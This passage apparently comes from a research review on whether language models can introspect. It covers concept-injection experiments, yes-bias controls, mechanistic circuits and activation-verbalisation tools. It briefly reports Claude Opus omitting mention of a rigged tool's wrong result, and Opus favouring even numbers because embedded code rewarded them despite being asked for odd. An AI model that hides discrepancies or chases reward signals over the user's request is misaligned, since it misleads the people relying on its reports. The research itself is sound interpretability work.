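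*Generalized Correctness Models* meets several of these conditions and found no consistent self-advantage. But the study trained the models to predict correctness, so it doesn't test the confidence that models state without such training. It also didn't separately analyze questions where the two models' results differ, which is where self-probes beat peer probes.

Even an outsider that matches the model's accuracy may be using different information. Researchers can check this by combining the two predictions, but any second opinion tends to improve on a single one, because some of the errors cancel out. The gain from adding the model's stated confidence $s$ to one outsider's estimate $a$ therefore has to exceed the gain from adding another outsider's estimate $b$:

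$$\text{AUROC}(a, s) - \text{AUROC}(a, b) > 0$$

Suppose one reader has an AUROC of 0.80. Adding the model's own confidence raises it to 0.84, while adding a second, equally good reader raises it to 0.83. Only the 0.01 difference could be evidence of private information, and distinguishing it from noise would take thousands of questions.

Even if self-reports were clearly more accurate than outsiders' estimates, we would not know which internal signal produced them. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that accurate self-reports can depend on something correlated with the signal they describe, rather than on the signal itself.

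## Whether models can detect changes made to their hidden states

A model's reports about its own uncertainty are hard to grade because nobody can look up how uncertain it really was. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a hidden state themselves and asking the model whether anything changed. They know whether they made a change, where they made it and what the added vector stands for, so they can mark the report right or wrong. The prompt is the same with and without the change, so an outsider who reads only the prompt can't do better than chance. Success therefore requires privileged access, which isn't required in experiments that ask models to predict labels computed from their hidden states.

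### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested nine Claude models, all now old, with a method called concept injection. It has four steps:

1. Lindsey prompts the model with "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 random words, records the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracts the average for other words. The result is a vector for that word's concept.
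2. A new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network. It then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
3. On injection trials, Lindsey steers the model with this vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials Lindsey adds nothing.
4. Another model grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and claim the detection before mentioning the concept.

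The order matters because a model can also notice an injection by reading its own text. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in an unrelated sentence, said this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was two thirds of the way through the network. The other models did worse. None of the standard models claimed a detection in 100 control trials, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants trained to refuse less often gave many false alarms, and models with no training beyond the initial text prediction did no better than chance.

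The model failed to detect most injections. Weak ones usually had no effect on its report, and very strong ones made the text incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm, so the vector had affected its wording even though it reported no injection. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to produce any detections, and at that size they produced 9 in 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

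### A general push towards "yes"

To check whether an injected vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a finer version of this control on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens, $\Delta = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect 97.3% of injections in the most favourable setting. But in that setting, injection raised $\Delta$ by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at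 0.999. A general shift towards "yes" therefore explained all of the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeats this result in the same model and notes that larger models may not have the problem.

Counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey did, can miss such a bias. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

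Suppose injection raises $\Delta$ by 4 on every question. If $\Delta$ starts at −4 on the detection question, the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 50%. If it starts at −12 on the control question "Is the Earth flat?", the probability rises from 0.0006% to 0.03%. The model still practically never says "yes" to the control question, so the control appears to show no shift toward "yes" even though $\Delta$ rose by the same amount.

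*Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models, makes this point but describes the bias differently. Injection tended to weaken strong preferences, shifting answers towards "yes" on obvious "no" questions and towards "no" on obvious "yes" questions. On average, answers to the detection question shifted no more than answers to factual questions, though some models showed large differences in either direction. *Introspection or confusion?* had already attributed the effect in small models to this kind of noise.

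Neither bias can explain success on a task where the model must identify which of several places changed. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which it was. Accuracy reached 88%, where chance is 10%. Llama also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. It beat chance on both tasks only when the injections were in early layers.

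Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the option of answering "none". The prompt listed ten labelled tokens, and the researchers injected a vector at one of them or at none. They took the answer from the scores for the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use its own text as evidence. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right position on 44% to 66% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without one, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. These figures come from the concepts the models had located best in earlier trials, so they overstate performance on an arbitrary concept. Results also varied with the labels. With digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

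The models didn't pick out the right position when random vectors of the same size were used, or when the concept's word replaced the labelled token in the text. So they weren't simply picking the position with the largest change or the most conspicuous word.

### Detection without identification

After a model says "yes", naming the concept is only weak evidence that it detected the change, because the vector that the researchers added makes related words more likely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, therefore separated detection from identification in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and counted only replies that were coherent or that denied having thoughts at all.

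| Model | Claims a detection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The ranges run from the worst injection layer to the best. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their errors should resemble it, such as "river" for "ocean".

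Three further experiments separated detection from identification. Making the model write the concept's word earlier in the conversation improved identification more than detection. Turning off the injection before the reply began left detection almost unchanged, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the injection layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, partly with the help of the vector. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people make up explanations for their own behaviour.

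The evidence for detection is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it didn't, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injection of its own more often than either, so a bias toward answering "yes" probably explains some, but not all, of the detections at that layer.

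*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 injection trials on the same Llama model, using Lindsey's stricter grading standard. At low strengths, the replies were coherent but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept amid nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald's percentages leave out incoherent replies, which can make a rare success look common. If 10% of replies are coherent and 30% of those claim a detection, only 3% of all trials produced a claimed detection. This may explain part of the disagreement.

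### Signals that the output doesn't show

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected the vector into the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. When the model answered, the only trace of the injection was in the stored states of the earlier tokens.

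Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% when the model had only a plain description of the experiment. The researchers then added a document that explained how a network can draw on its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if it were the last layer's, to check whether the plain prompt had left any signal inside the network. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began rising around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layer 60 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Testing only the model's answers would have missed this signal. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same rise and late drop in their two models, but on plain "no" questions, injection lowered the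 ratio of "yes" to "no" in the layers they examined.

The document's effect is hard to interpret because other wording worked as well or better. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies with and without an injection) was 50% with the plain description and 70% with the document, but the best of the 24 prompts reached 84%. That prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and contained a long stretch of filler text. At 84%, the model must have said "yes" on at least 68% of injection trials. Weakened preferences alone would raise that rate to 50% at most, so they can't fully explain the result. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a model could answer this question without checking its own state, because the injection makes a concept more active and therefore salient. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

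Their controls have a similar weakness to Lindsey's. Injection hardly changed the answers to obvious factual questions, but the probability of "yes" on those questions started near 0% or 100%, where even a large shift in scores barely affects it. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points. Under several prompts, this change was larger than the change on the detection question.

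Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They reshuffled the list each time, so a tendency to write "death" couldn't produce the right digit. In answers read from a late layer, the model picked "programming" and "death" correctly at least 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injected concept persists in the stored states, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The concept was easiest to recover under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

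### How the network produces the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. The researchers broke the network's processing into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Just after the injection layer, they found hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", features that become more active as an injection gets stronger and are each sensitive to different kinds of change. Evidence carriers suppress later features called gates, which promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. When the researchers reset the 200 most important gates to their usual values during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

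Macar and colleagues argue that models don't detect injected concepts merely because the injected vectors point towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction, adding a vector and subtracting it would have opposite effects. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, then injected the negative of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

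That result is evidence against a simple bias, but it doesn't rule out every kind of bias. Many gates are active when the model answers "no" to questions of all kinds. If a disturbance in any direction suppresses features that favour "no" in general, the model will also be less likely to say "no" to unrelated questions. The circuit would then help produce the bias that the controls are meant to exclude. The size of this effect depends on how much the same gates contribute to ordinary "no" answers.

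Training after the initial text-prediction stage was essential for detection. The base version of Gemma claimed a detection about 40% of the time with or without an injection. Macar and colleagues then compared successive published training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. After training on example responses, the model gave many false alarms and could not tell injection trials from controls. It could do so after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. Their own training runs gave the same result, whatever subjects the pairs covered, but the effect disappeared when they shuffled the preferences. None of this training was about injections, so it may have worked by giving the model a firm default of "no", which an injection could then disturb.

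The trained model also reports fewer changes than it can detect. Removing the direction in its hidden states that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Adding a single vector trained on examples of correct reports raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The 20% in Lindsey's experiment may therefore reflect how Claude was willing to describe itself as much as what its network could detect.

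Zou and colleagues found a similar division of labour among attention heads in the task with ten positions. One group of heads influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two later heads influence which position it reports. When the researchers gave the two groups outputs from injections at different positions, the models named the position given to the later heads 38% to 40% of the time and the position given to the other group 3% to 5% of the time. Macar and colleagues had found attention heads unimportant, but a difference between the tasks could explain this, since reporting a position requires moving information from that token to the end of the prompt.

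### An injection or a strange prompt

In all the two-way tests, an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so "someone altered my hidden states" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a condition to separate the two claims. In a long passage at the start of the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, couldn't stop thinking about it and must bring it up in every response. They changed nothing inside the network.

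They first gave the models Lindsey's two options, an injection or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms, but they also labelled many of the obsessive prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of obsessive prompts. With only two options, "injection" may be the more sensible answer to such a prompt, so this result alone doesn't undermine the claim that models can detect injections.

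Singh and colleagues then told the models that a third of the trials would contain an injection, a third a prompt that manipulated them, and a third neither. In their main version, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The table shows Llama's answers with a second wording, which presents the instructions as a conversation.

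| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive passage | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Llama reported either kind of interference, it chose "injection" on 52% of real injections and 38% of obsessive prompts. Llama may be able to tell them apart slightly, but far from reliably, and results varied widely between concepts. Every model and wording that passed the two-way test failed the three-way test.

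The experiment shows that passing a two-way test isn't evidence that a model detects interference with its hidden states specifically, since a model could pass by being sensitive to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the models lack a more specific ability. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, and the injections that worked best for Llama were at layer 2 of 80, not two thirds of the way up. A change that early is close to a change in the words themselves, so it is less surprising that a model would confuse it with a manipulated prompt.

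The failures also don't clearly show that models have a general oddity detector. A model could identify the obsessive passage just by reading it, but Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of those trials in the table. It either ignored the passage or didn't connect it with the instructions, and a model that makes this mistake may also fail to use whatever information it has about injections. Passing the test would be weak evidence too, because a model could use the visible text to call the trial a manipulated prompt whenever the text demands an obsession, and call any other oddity an injection.

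Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and doesn't translate the change directly into an answer. Their evidence for the last condition is that the models mostly kept answering "none" when the late heads carried the position but the earlier heads had their normal outputs. This answers the charge that the report is automatic, but Singh and colleagues could still ask whether anything in the circuit represents the change as a change in the model's own processing, which they require of a monitor.

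Other results support their view that models are poor at identifying the source of a change. Qwen did about as well when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they correctly described an injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) asked models that process images to report separately what they saw and what had been injected. With the original prompt, they correctly reported the concept as injected and not seen on 34.7% of trials. When the prompt lacked a sentence distinguishing thoughts from images, this fell to 10.0%, and reports that the concept was visible rose from 23% to 65% of trials. Asking about the injection first reduced correct reports to zero. None of these versions produced a false alarm in 62 trials without an injection, so models can avoid false alarms and still often be wrong about where the content came from.

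Lindsey found that Claude models could copy out a sentence while naming a concept injected over the same words, and all of them performed above chance. This shows that the injection didn't simply overwrite the text. But the questions specified which source to report on, so the models never had to identify it themselves.

### From an injected concept to natural uncertainty

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a state that doesn't fit its context, such as a vector for "bread" added during a conversation about neural networks. But uncertainty about a hard question does fit its context. If a model is unsure whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, its hidden states may be normal for that question, and an anomaly detector would detect nothing. The same is true of a confident mistake. A model could therefore detect every injection and still be unable to tell which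 of its answers are wrong.

The ability to detect one kind of injection doesn't easily transfer even to other kinds. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), also from November, found that language models don't report injected pain states. After an unrelated task, the models were asked whether anything had changed in their internal state while they read the task, and how intense the change was.

If injection weakens a model's preferences between answers, the model might report an injection because it has become less certain. A result from Macar and colleagues makes a simple version of this explanation unlikely. They compared the vectors of concepts that Gemma often detected with those it rarely did. The difference pointed towards words like "facts" and "knowledge" and away from "confused" and "ambiguous". Moving an injection towards the "confused" end made detection less likely, which is the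 opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty triggered the reports. A more direct test would be to ask the model the detection question alongside easy and hard trivia, without injecting anything. If the explanation is right, false alarms should be more common with the hard questions.

Kumaran and colleagues also made a known change, but with more natural material. They swapped hidden states between questions, which shifted the model's stated confidence. They asked the model only about its answer, not about the change. Asking about both after each swap would show whether a model can tell that its confidence came from somewhere else. If its confidence rating fell and it reported nothing unusual, it would be using the signal without being able to detect that someone had altered it.

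Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-monitoring. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states, and not only on whether the word suited the conversation. A confidence report could use the same information, but this information concerns what the model was going to say, not whether it was right. A model that was strongly disposed to answer "Sydney" would accept that answer as its own even if it was wrong.

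## When a detector counts as a monitor of the process

Suppose a model reliably reports that someone has altered its hidden states, or that its answer is probably wrong. Some part of the network must respond to the alteration or the error. But like the rattle of a failing engine, that part could vary with a fault without having the job of indicating it. The argument that the model is monitoring its own processing has four premises and a conclusion:

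1. A signal inside the network varies with another of the network's internal states.
2. The input text doesn't explain the variation.
3. A general sensitivity to anything strange doesn't explain it either.
4. Other processes in the network use the signal as information about the network's processing.
5. Therefore the network monitors its own processing.

### Testing the steps

Premise 1 is almost always true, because a network computes each hidden state from earlier ones. Singh and colleagues give the example of sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as negative relies on hidden states that represent the review's tone, but the label is about the review, and nobody takes it as evidence that the model is examining those states.

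Premise 2 is never literally true, because without an intervention the text and the weights determine every hidden state. Researchers can make it testable by altering a hidden state while keeping the text fixed, or by comparing the model with outsiders who read the same text. Satisfying it still isn't enough. A model that predicts its own output by simulating it uses information outsiders lack, but as Singh and colleagues point out, nothing in the network has to represent the simulation itself.

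The open models that confused injections with obsessive prompts don't support premise 3, but the conclusion depends on that premise less than it seems to. According to Singh and colleagues, a genuine monitor could represent what a state contains without any information about its source, much as people remember a fact but forget where they read it. A model could also identify injections by some telltale sign without representing its own states. So passing the three-way test is neither required for monitoring nor proof of it. The test does limit what a signal can represent. A signal that responds equally to injections and strange prompts can't represent "someone altered my hidden states", though it could still represent "my processing is abnormal".

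The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The evaluation stored after Gemma's answer affects its stated confidence, but the network could be using it as information about the answer ("Sydney is probably wrong") or about the process ("recall of this fact was poor"). Either would lower the confidence rating, but information about poor recall should also make the model less confident in other answers it recalled in the same way. Similarly, a factory inspector who finds a cracked part throws it away if the problem is only that part, but also checks other parts from the same press, including ones that look sound, if the problem is the press.

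Second-order confidence in Fleming and Daw's sense doesn't require information about the process. In the earlier example, let $a$ be +1 or −1 depending on the choice. The log-odds that the choice is right are then

$$2\,a\,x_{\text{eval}} + 1.66$$

The signal $x_{\text{eval}}$ is evidence about the dots, not about how the system reached its choice. The constant 1.66 reflects how reliable the choices usually are, but it is the same on every trial, so it gives no information about what happened on a particular one. A system could therefore detect more than half its errors with a simple sum. Singh and colleagues use "second-order" differently, for a computation about another internal state or process.

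### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective awareness.

| Criterion | Requirement | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state were different | A model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
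| Internality | The state affects the description from inside the network, not through text the model has already written | A steered model notices after a few sentences that it keeps returning to one subject |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state internally before or while describing it | A model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because researchers are stimulating neurons that favour that word |

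The report about love meets the other three criteria because it is true, it depends on the state, and it does so through an internal route. But the model doesn't recognise anything about its state until it writes the word.

Lindsey acknowledges that the injection experiments only give indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. The model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, and an injected impulse to write "love" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes". When the model does answer "yes", Lindsey infers that the network must first have registered something about the impulse, perhaps only that it was unusual in that context.

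### A detector that only measures length

Singh and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that could pass this indirect test. The norm of a hidden state is its length as a vector:

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

Adding a steering vector usually increases the norm of the hidden state. If the state has a norm of 100 and the added vector is perpendicular to it with a norm of 50, the sum has a norm of about 112. Suppose the network has a feature that switches on when the norm exceeds 105 and makes the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The network's reports could then be accurate, grounded and internal, and they would not simply put the injected concept into words. Yet the feature may only detect that the norm has passed a threshold, without monitoring the process that produced it.

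Whether the feature meets the criterion of metacognitive representation depends on whether "norm above 105" counts as registering a fact about the state. Lindsey defines the criterion without requiring a particular mechanism, and warns that the mechanisms behind the results could be shallow and narrowly specialised. Singh and colleagues require more, which they explain by comparison with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer uses its hidden states, but it may never obtain a description of them.

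They relate this to the philosopher William Ramsey's "job description challenge" (2007). If we call something a representation, we should be able to say what that explains beyond what we could explain by calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. The expansion of the metal explains all of this, so calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little. A building controller might instead store a temperature reading, compare it with the forecast and ignore it when the sensor is faulty. This behavior is hard to explain without mentioning what the reading is about.

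One objection is that the challenge may exclude too much. Once researchers understand a circuit completely, they can describe every part of it as a causal link, and the same would be true of a brain. Singh and colleagues avoid this by comparing the circuit behind a self-report with the circuits behind ordinary behaviour. They see no reason to call the self-report introspective if the circuits don't differ significantly. But they don't define a significant difference, and they acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation. It is therefore unclear what evidence would meet their standard.

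### Three kinds of stronger evidence

Singh and colleagues do list three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case, though none would be conclusive.

A signal should generalise in a way that fits what it supposedly represents. A signal for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, while one for "my recall is poor" should work for birth years and capital cities but needn't respond to a slip in long multiplication. The correctness direction learned from trivia transferred to other factual questions, as a recall signal should, but a signal that tracked how famous the subject of a question is might transfer too. Generalisation can rule out some interpretations of a signal without identifying the right one.

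Other parts of the network should also use the signal as information about processing, for example to hedge or to change the model's approach. A single use is weak evidence, since even the thermostat's strip has one. Several uses that make sense together would be stronger evidence. Suppose altering one signal made a model lower its confidence rating, word its answer more cautiously and look the fact up when it had a search tool. All three changes would make sense if the signal represented that recall was unreliable, but they could also make sense if it represented that the answer was doubtful.

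Finally, researchers should separate what the signal supposedly represents from the cue that activates it. For the norm detector, this means testing it on interventions that don't raise the norm and on high norms that occur without an intervention.

### Separating an intervention from a high norm

Adding these two cases to the usual ones gives four conditions. To intervene without raising the norm, researchers can add a vector $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ and then scale the result back to its original length:

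$$\mathbf{h}' = \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

The high norms without an intervention have to come from the text, because increasing a hidden state's norm directly would itself be an intervention. Researchers could search many prompts for ones that naturally produce a high-norm hidden state at the relevant token and layer. These prompts should look ordinary, so that strange text can't explain the model's report.

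Suppose a model claims that someone altered its hidden states at these rates:

| | Normal norm | High norm |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2% | 30% |
| Intervention | 6% | 38% |

The usual experiment compares only two rates: 2% with a normal norm and no intervention, and 38% with a high norm and an intervention. The norm accounts for 30 of the 36 points between them, although the comparison appears to show that the model detects interventions. A high norm raises the rate by 28 points without an intervention and by 32 with one, an average of 30. An intervention raises it by 4 points at a normal norm and by 8 at a high one, an average of 6.

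Other patterns would lead to different conclusions:

| When the model reports an alteration | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Whenever the norm is high | The report tracks the norm |
| Whenever there is an intervention | The report tracks interventions, or a cue other than the norm that goes with them |
| Whenever there is an intervention, a high norm or both | The report may track anything unusual |
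| Only when there is an intervention and a high norm | Neither is enough alone, perhaps because the detector adds up weak cues |

Existing results make it unlikely that some models use a detector that responds only to a hidden state's norm. Random vectors should lengthen a hidden state about as much as concept vectors of the same size, but the models detected or located the random vectors much less well. The models could still be responding to an unusual direction, which researchers would need to test separately. It would be harder to dismiss a detector that responded to any mismatch between a hidden state and what the earlier layers should have produced, because that mismatch defines an intervention.

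Researchers can test confidence with the same design, using failed recall in place of the intervention and an unfamiliar name in place of the high norm. Two experiments proposed earlier would provide cases where recall and familiarity don't match. Blocking recall makes the model fail on a familiar name, and teaching it new facts lets it succeed on an obscure one. If its confidence followed recall in both cases, familiarity couldn't be the whole explanation. But the confidence signal might still represent how good the answer is rather than how well recall worked.

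### Functional accounts and human self-knowledge

The strict standard may be unnecessary for many purposes. On a functional account, a system monitors a state if the state reliably causes accurate reports through any internal mechanism. A pilot needs an accurate fuel gauge, whether or not its float "represents" fuel. Likewise, someone using a language model needs its stated confidence to fall when its answer is likely to be wrong.

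The mechanism still matters in practice, because a report based on a cue fails when the cue stops tracking the state. A gauge that estimated fuel from hours flown would be wrong once the tank leaked. But a functionalist can require tests for such failures without making claims about representation. The remaining disagreement is largely about what we can conclude when a model passes those tests. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally. They object that terms such as "introspective awareness" suggest a dedicated ability to inspect hidden states, which functional success doesn't establish.

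People may not meet the strict standard either. The standard fits theories on which we know our own minds through an inner sense that scans our mental states, or through thoughts about those states. Carruthers, who criticized the animal experiments, argued in a 2011 book that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Alex Byrne (2018) defends a "transparent" procedure, in which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. For example, you would check whether you believe it is raining by looking out of the window instead of examining your beliefs.

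If either account is right, much ordinary self-knowledge doesn't come from a special faculty for inspecting mental states, and a model without such a faculty is more like people than it seems. Singh and colleagues reply that inferential introspection is easier to achieve and isn't what makes claims about introspective awareness in language models interesting.

A useful confidence report, though, may need only the transparent procedure. A person who is asked how sure they are that Canberra is the capital of Australia can answer by thinking about Australia, without thinking about their memory. Gemma may do something similar when it evaluates how well an answer fits a question. That evaluation can be informative even if it isn't about the model's processing. Reports of injected concepts are harder to explain this way, because nothing in the conversation corresponds to the injection.

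### Translating hidden states into text

Researchers can record every hidden state in a language model, and some use a second language model to translate those states into words. An activation oracle, for example, is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states that researchers insert into it. If an oracle wrote "the model doubts its recall of this fact", that statement could come from a representation of the first model's processing, but it could also come from the input text or from the oracle's own knowledge.

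Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two of these methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into a new prompt and lets the model continue, similar to the method that measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" were present. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole passage. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but not the recorded hidden states.

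| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model did at least as well as LIT on average, although LIT beat it on two of the six kinds of fact with Llama. These questions can't show whether a translation contains anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states. Given only the reconstructed text, Llama matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact. A translator could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

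In a further test, the translator had knowledge that the model under study lacked. It often answered from that knowledge, as if the other model had it too. This would be a serious problem for measuring confidence. A translator that has learned the capital of Australia might report that the model has low confidence in "Sydney" when only the translator has information against that answer.

Models also tend to explain their own hidden states better than other models do, which some researchers take as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues reply that a model already works in the format of its own hidden states, while another model has to learn it. Results from Li and colleagues illustrate how difficult that learning can be. Ministral answered many of the questions correctly from the text, but when Li and colleagues trained it to read Llama's hidden states, its accuracy was between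 0 and 0.20. Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84 when reading its own.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the hidden state

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that doesn't need questions with known answers. One copy of the model, $V$, describes a hidden state in words, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

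$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2\right]$$

The rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference, so the text wasn't mainly working as a secret code.

A description can contain false statements and still allow a hidden state to be rebuilt accurately. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the input, and the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the input text, so a description can help rebuild a state just by identifying the text's subject. The descriptions often included false details; one named a particular historical source when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only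 statements about the input this way, so the results don't show how often a statement such as "the model is unsure" is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some statements about processing with other methods. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and later registered that something was incorrect. A separate analysis of the network confirmed that the model calculated 491 early and that this influenced its answer. The analysis gave less support to the claim that the model registered an error, which is the part most relevant to confidence.

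The researchers also tested whether the model used the information in a description. They gave Opus a prompt that asked for an odd number but included code that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the hidden states and steered the model with the difference. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, which is evidence that it used the information about reward. The same procedure could test confidence by changing "unsure" to "sure" in the description of the hidden state after an answer. If stated confidence rose, researchers could then check whether other behaviour changed in ways that fit doubt about recall, not just doubt about the answer.

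Simpler tools avoid the problem of a translator that has its own knowledge. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to turn a hidden state into a list of concepts. A linear map can't reason about what the capital of Australia is, but if the list contained "doubt", we couldn't tell from it whether the doubt was about the answer, the recall or a character in a story.

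### Monitors in production

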